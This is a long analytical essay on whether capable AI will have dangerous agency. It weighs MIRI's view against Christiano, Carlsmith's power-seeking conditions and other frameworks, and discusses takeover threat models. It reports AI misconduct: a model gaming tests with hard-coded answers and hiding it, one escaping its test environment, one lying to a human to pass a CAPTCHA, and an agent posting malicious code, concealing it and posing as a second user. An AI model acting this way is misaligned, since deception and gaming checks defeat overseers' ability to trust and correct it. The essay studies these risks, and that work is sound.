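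The book's conclusion goes much further. The Argument's review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, lists three explicit premises, one of which is that a superintelligence will almost surely want something that destroys humanity as a side effect. That premise depends on both the claim that capable systems have goals and the claim about wrong goals.

MIRI's essay *The Problem* distinguishes skill at overcoming obstacles from the disposition to keep using that skill without getting distracted or losing motivation. MIRI thinks a superintelligence would almost certainly need both. Most critics accept that future AI will have the skill but doubt that the disposition has to come from the AI, since the people and software directing it could supply the persistence.

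Yudkowsky and Soares offer some evidence that AI models are already acquiring wants. In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, also from the supplement, they recall that OpenAI's model o1 escaped its test environment to fix a broken test. MIRI likewise observes that o1, which plans more than earlier language models did, also acts more tenaciously. Another OpenAI model, GPT-4, claimed to have a vision impairment to get a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA for it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes cheated on programming problems by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected, and users reported that it hid the cheating in other files. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training rewards whatever works, so more effective AIs tend to become more driven.

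The o1 case fits Soares's argument best, because the model met an unexpected obstacle and worked around it to reach its assigned goal. The cheating fits less well, because returning the expected answer takes no long plan. It supports the idea that models pursue what their training rewarded, but gives little evidence about whether skill at long tasks brings wanting with it.

### Whether the view treats machines as human

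Critics may complain that, by using the word "want", Yudkowsky and Soares project human psychology onto software. In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, they respond by rejecting two mistakes, even when the mistake favours their own conclusion. One is to assume that an AI is like a person. Someone making this mistake might predict that AIs will resent working without pay and take revenge, but a machine can be highly intelligent without the circuitry that makes humans vengeful. The other is to assume that an AI is like a runaway lawnmower, which carries on blindly because it doesn't understand what people meant. A sufficiently skilled AI would understand its operators perfectly well, but Yudkowsky and Soares worry that it wouldn't care.

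Yudkowsky and Soares use Kasparov to illustrate the second mistake. In 1989 he told an interviewer that no machine would ever beat him, because intelligence included intuition and imagination. Seven years later, an early version of Deep Blue gave up a pawn in a way that he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and a year after that he lost to the computer. An ambitious human player who lost all passion for chess would play much worse, but Deep Blue found strong moves by a method that didn't involve passion. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI could likewise pursue an outcome tenaciously without feeling any desire.

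The theoretical computer scientist Lance Fortnow reviewed the book and was not persuaded. In *Computers Don't Want*, Fortnow (2025) describes a computer as a device that follows simple instructions and has no desires. He accepts that simple instructions can produce enormous complexity. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, implies that no general method can determine from a program's code what its output will be like. But he argues that our failure to understand a program isn't evidence that it has agency. If an AI seems to pursue goals, he attributes this to its training. He worries more that people will misuse AI or trust it too much.

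Some of his readers replied that brains may also be doing computation, in which case computation can at least produce a strong appearance of desire. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer more simply that they never claimed more than the appearance. If a program copies itself to another computer whenever someone tries to delete it, the engineers have the same problem whether they call this wanting to survive or a property of its training.

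Fortnow's complaint about metaphor still has some force. When a person wants something, we expect the want to last from one day to the next and to affect what they do in unfamiliar situations. A definition based on behaviour doesn't guarantee this, because it covers only the obstacles that a system has overcome. We need separate evidence to assume that the system will pursue the same thing elsewhere.

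One commenter on Soares's essay made a similar point about chess programs, which do nothing if someone overturns the board. The commenter argued that either they don't want to win, and long-term planning is possible without wanting, or they do, and wanting is weak evidence of danger. Another commenter replied that a chess program wants to win only within the small world covered by its inputs and training. A model trained on all the data humanity has, and able to produce any text, has much wider limits. This reply keeps the definition intact, but it means that wanting is dangerous only in a system that can recognise human interference as an obstacle and do something about it.

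### Christiano's objection

Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on people's ratings of their answers, replied to Soares in 2023. He agreed that more powerful AI systems were more likely to want things, but he thought Soares had overstated the connection between wanting things and being able to do long tasks.

A person could complete a long project by repeatedly asking a model "Which action would do most to achieve X?" and following its advice, asking again after every setback. Christiano's test is to ask the same model about a different outcome, Y. If its advice is equally good, it may have been using its knowledge of what leads to what, without wanting X. The person controls what the model pursues by changing the question, whereas arguments for catastrophe depend on people being unable to control what an AI wants or to test for it. Christiano accused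 Soares of switching between two senses of wanting. In one sense, an AI that does a long task wants the result by definition, but it doesn't follow that the AI would undermine safety tests to get it.

Soares had already argued, in an earlier comment that a defender quoted, that an AI which only gives advice does not avoid the problem. Consider a biologist doing a series of experiments. A complete plan made in advance would have to say what to do after every possible result, including results that would force the biologist to rethink the theory. No one could write such a plan. An advice-giving AI could therefore respond to a hard enough request in only a few ways:

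- It finds no plan, or runs out of time and memory.
- Its plan is to set another reasoner running, which then makes the decisions.
- It asks for a constant stream of observations and gives instructions one step at a time, which people will usually not understand.

In the first case the AI is useless. In the other two, people depend on a reasoner that responds to events as they happen, and its aims have to be right.

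Critics replied that a reasoner can respond to events without caring how they turn out. One described an AI working on a six-month project while a person rated how promising its actions looked each hour. Such an AI would probably learn to take actions the reviewer liked, and would have little reason to care about the project's final result. It might do the project less well than an AI trained on final results, but it is uncertain how much less, and training on the results of long projects is expensive. The same critic compared this to a company, where a manager can achieve a long-term goal through employees who think only about their current instructions. A defender of the view answered that companies work because bosses give employees strong incentives, which make them want what the company needs.

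#### The model and the system around it

Other defenders applied the argument to the whole system rather than the model alone. An AI agent usually consists of a language model and *scaffolding*, software that keeps track of a plan, prompts the model for the next step, carries it out and returns the result to the model. The combined system might keep pursuing one goal even if the model has no goal of its own. One commenter, who described this possibility but did not expect it to happen, added that people have a reason to give such systems more and more freedom, because a system that can remove its own obstacles is more efficient. The system could then become dangerous even if no neural network in it had goals.

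The defenders are right that Soares's definition applies to the combination. A combined system that pursues a harmful goal does the same damage wherever the goal is stored. But this answer weakens his second claim, because other people can read and change a goal that someone wrote into the instructions, and such a goal is much less likely to be a tangle of wants that nobody chose. The dispute is then largely about how much of an agent's persistence comes from its instructions and how much from training.

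A critic on Christiano's side conceded that this reassurance would disappear if most of an agent's power came from *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. One defender expected this to happen, because anyone who trained an agent this way would gain power from it. Companies have since made reinforcement learning a major part of training their models, with o1 the first conspicuous example. This has weakened the critics' reassurance, but they are still right that skill at a task is different from a lasting desire for its result.

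### Wants that people can see or outweigh

A defender of Soares complained that the critics were answering a claim Soares hadn't made. His title concerns whether capable AI will want things, and whether those wants will be hidden or uncontrollable is a separate question. On this reading, people should first accept that capable AI will want things, then ask whether they can see and control what it wants. For instance, language models often write out their reasoning before they act, so people can look there for the models' goals. The defender agreed that humanity would be in fairly good shape if this reasoning stayed honest and readable in systems at least as capable as people, but was studying how models might start to use euphemisms when considering whether they were misaligned.

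This makes Soares's claim easier to defend and much less alarming. A critic replied that if Soares meant only this, he would have done better to give examples of language models achieving goals and point out that more competent models would be frightening if their goals conflicted with ours.

The later review also describes ways an AI could want a distant result without turning on people. It could also want to act with integrity, and this could outweigh its desire for the result when the two conflict. People are often like this. An accountant may badly want her firm to survive and still refuse to falsify its books. Or the AI's desire for the result could be of a kind that never makes betraying its operators attractive, even in situations unlike its training. People could also avoid building AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer thinks all three options face serious difficulties,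 and criticises Soares for discussing none of them.

MIRI's comparison with Stockfish doesn't help much here, because the engine's programmers never gave it a second aim that could compete with winning. MIRI's better reply is that developers have no reliable way to give an AI any chosen aim, including integrity. It notes that an AI can give the answers its developers want on an ethics test without sharing their values. If that is correct, an AI's desire to be honest is as likely to come out wrong as its other desires. But the case for danger then depends mostly on how badly training instils goals, which the argument about obstacles can't establish.

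### Christiano's warning in 2026

In November 2026, Christiano told an audience in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years (Field 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). By a takeover he meant that AI systems pursuing goals would be in charge, and that one person would have as little chance of stopping them as of stopping the US military. *Driverless* (Wells 2026) reports that he put the risk at "something like a coin flip" if development continued as fast as possible. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in an interview that the risk over the next year was closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

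Field reports that Christiano and Hinton, who spoke at the same event, gave as their reason that training gives an AI an incentive to get high scores and doesn't teach it to help people. This should not be read as a concession to Soares. Christiano had made a very similar argument in his 2023 reply. He thought that a system which earned high reward in many different contexts was especially likely to want reward, or something that reliably went along with it. He expected this tendency to grow as models became more competent, but did not think it had much to do with the length of their tasks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, comments that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

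One of Christiano's examples fits both accounts. In a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on the software site GitHub to complete a challenge. When the code's maintainers stood in its way, the agent hid what it had done and created a second identity, which posed as a user and argued that the change was reasonable. Soares would recognise a system treating people as obstacles, while Christiano presents the episode as AI learning to game the process that grades it.

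The two explanations lead to different remedies. If Soares is right, any AI that is good enough at long tasks will be hard to stop, however it was trained, unless its developers first learn how to give it the right goals. If high scores are the problem, developers can make some progress by improving what they reward. According to Patel's summary of the interview, Christiano expects better grading to help for the next few generations of models. He is not optimistic beyond that, and thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping a superintelligence under control.

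### What the view predicts

MIRI expects AI systems to look more goal-directed as they get better at long-term tasks. Christiano wanted a more precise claim, and in 2023 he asked for an example of a task that AI could not do until it wanted things. He suspected that Soares would still be writing essays arguing for this view after AI had made research ten times faster.

The answers were not very satisfactory. One defender repeated an earlier suggestion by Soares to train a model only on material from before 1990, ask it what superintelligent machines should do, and see whether it comes up with the indirect ways of specifying their goals that researchers proposed later. This would test whether a model can think originally, but it is hard to see how it would test whether it wants anything. Another commenter predicted that AIs would clearly want things by the time they could reliably trade on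 their own behalf rather than for a person or company.

One sceptic of this view predicted that AI would manage long tasks, such as writing books with foreshadowing, without "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", meaning goals that stay the same across situations. The sceptic gave a 70 per cent chance that by 1 December 2025 an AI could write novels that blinded judges preferred at least half the time to a random novel from a typical American bookshop. If that happened, the sceptic was 85 per cent confident that an AI as "tool-like" as GPT-4 could do it. The sceptic expected any agency to come mainly from scaffolding that prompts the model to plan, criticise its work and try again.

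Someone objected that the whole disagreement was about whether a system would be "tool-like", which nobody knew how to measure. The sceptic suggested asking a random sample of AI researchers how much the system seemed to want things, and leaving the bet unresolved if the answer wasn't obvious. The deadline has passed, but a good novel would not have settled the argument without an agreed test of whether the system that wrote it was tool-like.

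Both sides' predictions could also come true. Suppose an AI spends a year building a bridge, overcomes every setback, and then works just as hard on demolishing the bridge when its owner asks. Soares could say it wanted each result in turn, and the sceptic could say it had no goal that lasted across situations. People would have to see whether it resisted the second instruction to tell whether it had the kind of want Christiano considers dangerous.

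## The view that dangerous agency is a set of separate conditions

Some writers have given up placing AI systems on a single scale of agency. They instead list the separate features a system would need before it tried to take power from people, then ask whether AI systems have each feature and whether developers could leave it out. For example, a single scale is difficult to apply to an AI that builds a bridge and then demolishes it on request, because the AI plans well but has no aims that last beyond each instruction.

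### Carlsmith's three properties

Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) has a short list. The systems that worry him have three properties:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
- *Agentic planning*: it has objectives, uses models of the world to work out plans for achieving them, and carries those plans out.
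- *Strategic awareness*: those models represent, with reasonable accuracy, what would follow from gaining and keeping power over people and the environment.

The argument from instrumental convergence depends on all three conditions. An AI will acquire computers to help with its goal only if it chooses actions for their results and knows what more computers would do for it. If it is bad at everything that brings power, its attempts to gain power pose little threat.

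By "agentic planning", Carlsmith means something like what a person does when they plan a trip from New York to San Francisco and then take it. He prefers "planning" to "trying" because people will say that a microwave is trying to warm their food, but not that it is planning to. The system need not maximise expected utility, keep the same objectives in all circumstances or plan all the time. It can consist of many parts that are not planners themselves, and it can even be a system that only answers questions. It only has to behave enough like a planner for people to predict its behaviour in the same way.

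An AI has strategic awareness if it can predict what would happen if it had more computing power, or if it tried to stop people from turning it off, about as well as a human could, and uses those predictions in its plans. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, plans but lacks strategic awareness because it models only the board. The language model GPT-3 might lack it for a different reason. It could contain a lot of information about how companies become powerful, but if it writes an excellent business plan on request, it isn't choosing its words to make the business succeed.

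Carlsmith deliberately set a low threshold for advanced capability, so a system could meet it without being much of a threat. He knew of no threshold that was both necessary and sufficient for danger, and he doubted that one exists.

### The conditions in Carlsmith's revision

Carlsmith later decided that he had been too vague about how an AI gets from "power would be useful" to "I will seek power", a criticism that Thorstad and others had also made. He set out more detailed conditions in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* in 2024 and revised them in a February 2025 essay, *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* In his terms, an AI "goes rogue" when it seeks to gain and keep power in harmful ways that nobody intended. He sorts the conditions for this into agency, motivation and incentives.

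There are four agency conditions:

1. The AI can search through plans, choose between them by some criteria and carry them out.
2. Such planning actually drives its behaviour in the case at hand. People can plan too, but much of what they do doesn't come from a plan.
3. Its later behaviour is consistent enough to complete the plan. Someone who resolves to go to the gym every day and soon stops going fails this condition.
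4. The plans it considers include a rogue one.

An AI can fail the fourth condition in two ways. It might be like most employees, who have never thought about embezzling from their company and would reject the idea at once if they did. Or it might be like a sociopath who hasn't thought of robbing an elderly neighbour but would gladly do it if it occurred to him. Carlsmith considers the second case much less reassuring, because people's safety would then depend on a superintelligence continuing to overlook something it would like to do.

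The first motivation condition is that the AI cares at least a little about causing some outcome in the world. It need not value the outcome for its own sake. An AI that only wanted to act in ways some ideal judge would approve of could still meet the condition, if the judge would approve of it causing some outcome. The second is that the AI cares about outcomes far enough in the future that it would have time to gain power and then use it. An AI that has to finish a piece of code in ten minutes may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if they would help. How far ahead it has to look depends on how quickly it can gain power, so an AI that could take over in a week would need much less patience than one that needed ten years.

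Some AI systems might value power for its own sake, perhaps because training rewarded them for acquiring it. Carlsmith mostly sets this possibility aside. Instrumental convergence gives no reason to expect such systems, since whether they arise depends on what a particular kind of training produces.

### The employee who considers stealing

The incentive conditions concern whether going rogue makes sense for the AI, all things considered. Carlsmith reduces the decision to a choice between the AI's best rogue option and its best alternative. He illustrates this choice with an employee deciding whether to hack into her company's payment system.

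She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. If she succeeds, she gets about ten million dollars but has to leave the country and live under another name. Four of her attitudes affect the decision:

- *Satisfaction* is how happy she is with the alternative, which is to keep doing her job.
- *Ambition* is how much she wants ten million dollars in a life on the run.
- *Inhibition* is how much she objects to what she would have to do along the way, such as lying and stealing.
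- *Failure aversion* is how much she wants to avoid the cases where the attempt fails. Failing to get into the system might cost her little, but the police might also catch her.

Carlsmith gives no formula, and he doesn't assume that an AI calculates this exactly. A rough version of the comparison is that she steals if

$$p(A - I) - (1 - p)F > S$$

where p is her chance of success and the other letters stand for ambition, inhibition, failure aversion and satisfaction. Suppose that ambition is worth 100 to her, inhibition 30, failure aversion 40 and satisfaction 20. With an even chance of success, the left side is 35 minus 20, or 15. That is less than 20, so she stays at her desk.

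With these invented numbers, any one of several modest changes would lead her to steal. Stealing would be worth 26 if her chance of success rose to 60 per cent, 30 if she had no objection to lying and stealing, and 25 if failure were half as bad. If she liked her job half as much, staying would be worth only 10. Ten million dollars would be useful to her in all these cases, as it was in the original case, where she decided not to steal.

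The same calculation shows that the company can prevent the theft in several ways, such as improving its security, paying her more or hiring someone more honest. Carlsmith distinguishes *option control*, which changes what an agent is able to do, from *motivation control*, which changes what it wants. He thinks the debate about AI has concentrated on extreme versions of each, such as precautions that would work however bad the AI's motives were, or an AI that people could trust with any amount of power. Societies rarely achieve either extreme with people. They make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

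The comparison with an employee is too reassuring in one respect, because her objection to stealing came from her upbringing, while an AI's developers have to produce its inhibitions through training. MIRI doubts they can do this reliably. Carlsmith's framework shows why inhibitions would help but gives no reason to expect an AI to have the right ones.

### Other lists of what makes an agent

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed six traits of goal-directed agency in 2020. Self-awareness means the system understands that it is part of the world and that its behaviour affects the world. Planning means it considers a wide range of plans, including long ones, and consequentialism means it chooses between them by the value of their outcomes. Scale is sensitivity to effects that are far away in space and time. Coherence means the system works as a unit towards the chosen plan, and flexibility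 means it changes the plan when circumstances change.

Ngo treats each trait as a spectrum and thinks an AI could be high on some and low on others. An AI trained only on impersonal data might have an excellent model of physics that didn't include the AI itself. A satellite navigation system is slightly consequentialist, since it sends drivers around traffic jams, but it has little of the other traits. Ngo also separates agency from what an agent's goals are. An AI with all six traits might never seek power if its goal were to remain subordinate to people.

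The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, describes agency in a way that applies to bacteria and people as well as to machines. He has five dimensions:

- *Goal-directedness*: the system aims for certain states in many situations and maintains them against disturbance.
- *Autonomy*: it starts its own activity and, at a higher level, learns from experience.
- *Efficacy*: it affects the world without needing someone else to act for it.
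- *Planning*: it can pursue goals through a series of connected decisions.
- *Intentionality*: it acts for reasons, which it can reflect on and accept or reject.

A system without some goal-directedness is not an agent. The other four dimensions are independent of one another in principle. For example, people with locked-in syndrome, who can move only their eyes, are high on every dimension except efficacy. Dung suggests that at least four of the five dimensions matter for existential risk, but leaves open what role intentionality plays. An AI that reflected on its goals might be harder to predict, but it might also be less inclined to seek power.

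*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025), written mainly for regulators, rates a system from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality, and calls the result its agentic profile. *Nature* published the framework in August 2026 as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance*. Efficacy depends on both how much a system can change its environment and what kind of environment it is, so a system with full control of a simulation scores 3, the same as one with little control over physical objects. Goal complexity runs from a single goal pursued directly to goals that the system generates for itself, and generality runs from one specialised task to everything the human mind can do.

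The table below shows roughly which items on the five lists correspond. A dash means that an account has no corresponding item.

| Feature | Carlsmith (2021) | Carlsmith (2025) | Ngo | Dung | Kasirzadeh and Gabriel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues outcomes | Part of agentic planning | Consequentialism | Consequentialism | Goal-directedness | Part of goal complexity |
| Makes plans | Agentic planning | Planning ability | Planning | Planning | Goal complexity |
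| Acts on its plans and completes them | Part of agentic planning | Planning-driven behaviour; consistent execution | Coherence | Part of planning | – |
| Adapts when things change | – | – | Flexibility | Part of autonomy | Part of goal complexity |
| Looks far ahead | – | Time horizon | Scale | Part of planning | Part of goal complexity |
| Understands its own position | Strategic awareness | Needed to consider rogue plans | Self-awareness | – | – |
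| Acts without people's help | – | Affects its options | – | Autonomy; efficacy | Autonomy; efficacy |
| Is skilled at many or important tasks | Advanced capability | Affects its options | – | – | Generality; part of efficacy |
| Reflects on its reasons | – | – | – | Intentionality | – |
| Has sufficient reason to seek power | A later premise | Incentive conditions | Depends on its goals | – | – |

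All five accounts of agency include planning towards an outcome. They disagree most about whether agency also includes the freedom and the ability to affect the world that people give a system. Dung and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel include these, so on their accounts a company can make an AI less of an agent by taking away its tools. On Carlsmith's account, taking away the tools gives the AI worse options but doesn't change its agency.

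The accounts also differ in how far they separate agency from skill. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scales include goal complexity and generality, which are largely skills, so a more capable AI counts as more of an agent almost by definition. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes three dimensions that are meant to be independent of intelligence: how rigid a system's preferences are across tasks, how far it can proceed without asking people, and how persistently it pursues a goal when its first approach fails. Testing whether agency grows with capability requires dimensions like these, because if the measure of agency includes skill, the answer is partly fixed in advance.

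### A chess engine, a coding agent and a system that could seize power

A chess engine meets some of Carlsmith's conditions. It searches through plans, acts on the one it rates highest and aims at an outcome within the game. But it searches only sequences of legal moves, so it can't find a rogue plan, and it has no goals beyond the game. Dung gives a chess engine as an example of minimal goal-directedness. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate AlphaGo, a similar system, at 3 for autonomy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 each for efficacy and generality.

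On these accounts, playing better chess doesn't bring an engine any closer to taking over the world, because it could become far stronger and still lack strategic awareness. This gives lists of conditions a clear advantage over the view that danger depends on how strongly a system steers, which reaches the same conclusion only by adding a separate requirement of breadth.

A coding agent, which works through a programming task by itself, is a harder case. Carlsmith thought in early 2025 that existing AI agents already met four of the conditions, at least weakly: they could plan, planning drove what they did, they carried out their plans, and they aimed at outcomes. He was less sure whether they considered rogue plans and whether they looked far enough ahead.

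The episode on GitHub that Christiano cites suggests that some agents now consider plans their operators would forbid. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, identifies the model as Anthropic's Mythos 5, then unreleased. Fourie treats its deception of the people who maintained the code as anecdotal evidence of instrumental goals, which an AI adopts because they help with the goal it was given. This deception is a small-scale version of what Carlsmith's fourth agency condition describes. But the agent was still working on the challenge it had been set, and Fourie's account gives no evidence that its goals included gaining power for later use.

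More systematic evidence is weak and out of date. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that might contribute to a loss of control. It rated agency and self-preservation as "weakly plausible", and found that the evidence leaned against models having situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge of themselves and their circumstances. These ratings reflect the quality and direction of the evidence, and are not estimates of probability. No study was good enough to support a stronger finding that a property was present. The models studied all dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

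The incentive conditions help explain why a coding agent might misbehave in small ways long before it attempted anything large. Cheating on a test takes little time, may well succeed, and may have no consequences if it fails. Trying to take over a country would almost certainly fail, and would probably stop the agent from finishing its task. An AI can therefore meet the conditions for one kind of rogue behaviour but not another. Seeing an agent cheat is evidence that it has few inhibitions about cheating, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if it could seize power.

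An agent that could seize power would meet all the conditions at once. It would understand how people hold power, consider taking it from them, and care about something far enough ahead for the power to be useful. By default, Carlsmith imagines dangerous agents that pursue objectives over more than about a month. Such an agent needn't start with much freedom or reach. Dung thinks a system that can act only through people is easier to stop, but it might deceive them or gradually find ways to act for itself.

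### Whether the conditions arrive together

If AI systems acquired all these features at the same time, a single scale would describe them as well as a list. Dung's claim that his dimensions are independent doesn't rule this out, because it means only that we can coherently imagine a system that has one without another. Whether companies build such systems depends on how they train AI and what their customers want.

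Systems have so far been quite uneven across these dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a Waymo self-driving taxi at 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, but 2 for generality. Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it can use tools, gets 3 for autonomy, efficacy and generality, and 4 for goal complexity. But several dimensions rose together when developers turned language models into agents. ChatGPT-3.5, an earlier chatbot without tools, scores one level lower than Claude on autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity, and the same on generality. These scores are the two authors' judgements about a handful of systems, so they illustrate the pattern more than they measure it.

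Ngo argued in 2020 that training has to select for agency, which doesn't simply emerge from intelligence. He could imagine a language model learning, without acquiring any of his six traits, to answer questions that no human could. But he expected that intelligence would make the traits easier to acquire, and that economic pressure would push researchers towards the training methods that produced the most agentic systems.

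Carlsmith expects AI to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something very near them, by default, because companies are trying to build AI that works like an excellent employee. An AI that can manage a week-long coding project has to make plans, carry them out and care about the result. If it is also good at finding unusual ways to reach a goal, it will probably be able to think of rogue ones. This comes close to the claim that wanting comes with capability, although Carlsmith's reason is more about what companies want to sell.

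He makes an exception for the time horizon. People mostly want AI for fairly short work, and hardly anyone wants a system that tries to make as much money as possible for the rest of time. Some tasks run for years, though, such as managing a pension or helping a company grow. A long horizon could also appear by accident. If developers train an AI to avoid harm, it may learn to care about harm in the distant future.

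Developers seem likely to find the first three agency conditions hard to separate, since an AI that failed any of them would be a poor employee. There is no similar reason to expect an AI to have a ten-year horizon or lack inhibitions, because it could write good software with a horizon of a few hours and a strong objection to deceiving people. If treating the conditions as separate is useful for making AI safer, it is mostly because of the long horizon and the lack of inhibitions.

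### Whether a list gives a threshold

None of the accounts establishes how much of each feature makes a system dangerous, which a regulator would want to know. Uuk and colleagues decline to combine their eight ratings into a single estimate, because the properties are necessary but may not be sufficient even together, and nobody has a validated model of how they combine.

Adding up the ratings doesn't help, because the levels are only ranks and there is no reason to think that a step in autonomy is worth the same as a step in generality. The Waymo taxi's four ratings add up to 14 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to 13, but this doesn't show that the taxi is more of an agent. On Dung's rule, one system is more agentic than another only if it is at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. Since the taxi is ahead on autonomy and Claude on generality, neither is more agentic than the other.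 This answer is sensible, but it doesn't rank the systems that a regulator most needs to compare.

If the conditions really are necessary, a list can still do something useful. A developer could show that a system is safe from this kind of takeover by showing that it clearly fails one condition, without measuring the rest. There are three difficulties with relying on this:

- The conditions are necessary only for one route to disaster. An AI that valued power for its own sake wouldn't need another goal to make power useful, and people might hand over control to AI systems that never sought it.
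- A safe level on one condition can depend on the others, as with an AI that needs less patience because it can gain power faster.
- A condition that a system fails today may not stay failed, especially if other people can give the same model new tools or a longer task.

Work on loss of control has mostly dealt with these difficulties by extending the lists. *SysAdmin* (2026), a study of power-seeking in AI models, takes loss of control to require both capabilities and *propensities*, which are tendencies to use those capabilities in harmful ways. It counts agency and deception as capabilities and power-seeking as a propensity. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) treats the deployment environment as a further factor. Longer lists make an assessor less likely to overlook something important, but they also make a single threshold harder to find, because the same model may be safe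 in one product and dangerous in another.

### When weak motives are enough

Bostrom calls the extreme case a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead in technology and other resources big enough for its holder to dominate the world completely. Carlsmith thinks the traditional argument for catastrophe assumes something a little stronger, that a superintelligence could take over very easily, by many different routes, and with success almost guaranteed.

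This assumption makes most of the incentive conditions irrelevant. If success is almost certain, the AI can ignore the consequences of failure. And if it has many routes, it can look for one that involves nothing it objects to. It is as if the employee could get the ten million dollars without risk, lying, stealing or leaving home. Failure aversion and inhibition would then drop out of the formula, and she would take the money if she even slightly preferred having it. In the same way, an AI would take control if it even slightly preferred a world that it controlled.

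One of Bostrom's examples is an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* uses this example to show that the less an AI would gain from a takeover, the more likely success must be for an attempt to be worthwhile. Suppose the AI is already 99.9 per cent sure it has made the paperclip, and controlling the world would make it certain. If an attempt has a 1 per cent chance of failing, and people would destroy the paperclip after a failure, the attempt lowers the chance that the paperclip survives to 99 per cent, so the AI does better by leaving the world alone. It gains from an attempt only if the chance of failure is below 0.1 per cent.

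Carlsmith raises two further problems. First, the AI's motivation depends on how much it wants the takeover that is actually available. Someone might like to rule a peaceful, flourishing kingdom but have no use for one that they could conquer only by destroying it with nuclear weapons. Second, the AI may also care about other things. Carlsmith imagines a person who wants to make one paperclip and to spend the week with their family. If taking over the world meant a month away from home, they could easily decide to stay and be slightly less sure about the paperclip. Defenders of the argument can answer both points by assuming a more powerful AI, which could win the kingdom undamaged and without giving up the other things it cares about. But then the conclusion depends more on how powerful the AI is and less on what kind of agent it is. At this extreme, Carlsmith's position becomes similar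 to the view that the danger lies in how strongly a system steers.

One reader of *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* replied that a takeover could be easy and still not be rational. An AI might earn wealth lawfully by selling its services and get most of what it wanted without a fight. Takeover's advantage over compromise might also shrink as takeover became easier. Another reader thought that the assumption that takeover is easy already covered the costs of a conflict. The first reader is right that an easy takeover isn't necessarily a rational one. In the terms of the formula, trade raises the AI's satisfaction, and an easy takeover doesn't guarantee higher ambition. But trade might be enough only for an AI with limited goals, such as a comfortable share of the world's resources, and would not be enough for one that wanted all of them. A third reader expected a misaligned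 AI to see almost no value in any future that people found acceptable, in which case even generous terms wouldn't tempt it.

If takeover is hard, or possible only by a few routes, an AI's inhibitions matter much more. With many routes open, an AI that had learned not to lie might still mislead people in a way it didn't count as lying. If it could succeed only by hacking data centres or deceiving officials, developers would have a short list of things to train it not to do. Carlsmith thinks a few broad inhibitions, such as not manipulating people and not doing anything they would disapprove of on the spot, might block most routes. This works only if training produces those inhibitions.

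He finds it disturbingly plausible, but far from obvious, that the first superintelligence would have a decisive strategic advantage if AI advanced very quickly. Somewhat weaker AI systems would already exist, and people could use them to strengthen computer security and watch the new system. Rival companies would also have powerful AI.

The same systems might go rogue too, and several AI systems could take over together even if none could do it alone. They would also all have to be misaligned and able to coordinate, and each would have to expect a large enough share of the result. Copies of one model would probably meet these conditions more easily than models that different companies have trained in different ways, though each copy could still want power only for itself. Carlsmith is more hopeful about preventing a single AI from gaining a decisive advantage than about avoiding this wider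 vulnerability, because his hope for the first depends on the work of other powerful AI systems.

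## The view that capability can be had without dangerous agency

If dangerous agency has several ingredients, developers could try to leave one out. An AI might understand biology better than any person and still take no actions of its own, have no goal that lasts beyond its current task, or have no preference about what happens in the world. The case for such systems rests on the difference between knowing how to bring something about and trying to do so. For example, an epidemiologist can predict an epidemic without wanting one. Christiano also relied on this distinction in his reply to Soares.

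Holden Karnofsky, Eric Drexler and Yoshua Bengio have each proposed AI that would be capable without being dangerously agentic. Karnofsky's would lack the power to act, Drexler's would lack open-ended goals, and Bengio's would have no preference between outcomes.

### Tool AI

In May 2012 Karnofsky, who then helped run the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the work of the Singularity Institute (later MIRI). In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) objected that the institute assumed advanced AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores routes on factors such as distance and traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings and get another. No part of the program is trying to get the car anywhere, so tricking the driver would serve no purpose.

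In Karnofsky's scheme, a tool AI and an agent both use data to work out which action would most increase a chosen quantity. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool reports it, along with its likely consequences and the other actions that scored well.

Karnofsky thought this should be the default picture of advanced AI, since nearly all software could already run this way. IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could just as easily have displayed its candidate answers with their scores. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* also responds to some early doubts. If more data would help, the tool can report what to collect and why, and people can decide whether to collect it. If people want a better tool, they can use the current one to improve it in a process that stops after a fixed number of rounds.

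*Tools versus agents* describes a hypothetical AI that people ask to prevent human suffering. The AI finds two plans, one to kill all humans and the other to cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, whereas a tool would report the plans to a person, who would reject the first at once.

### When people cannot check the plan

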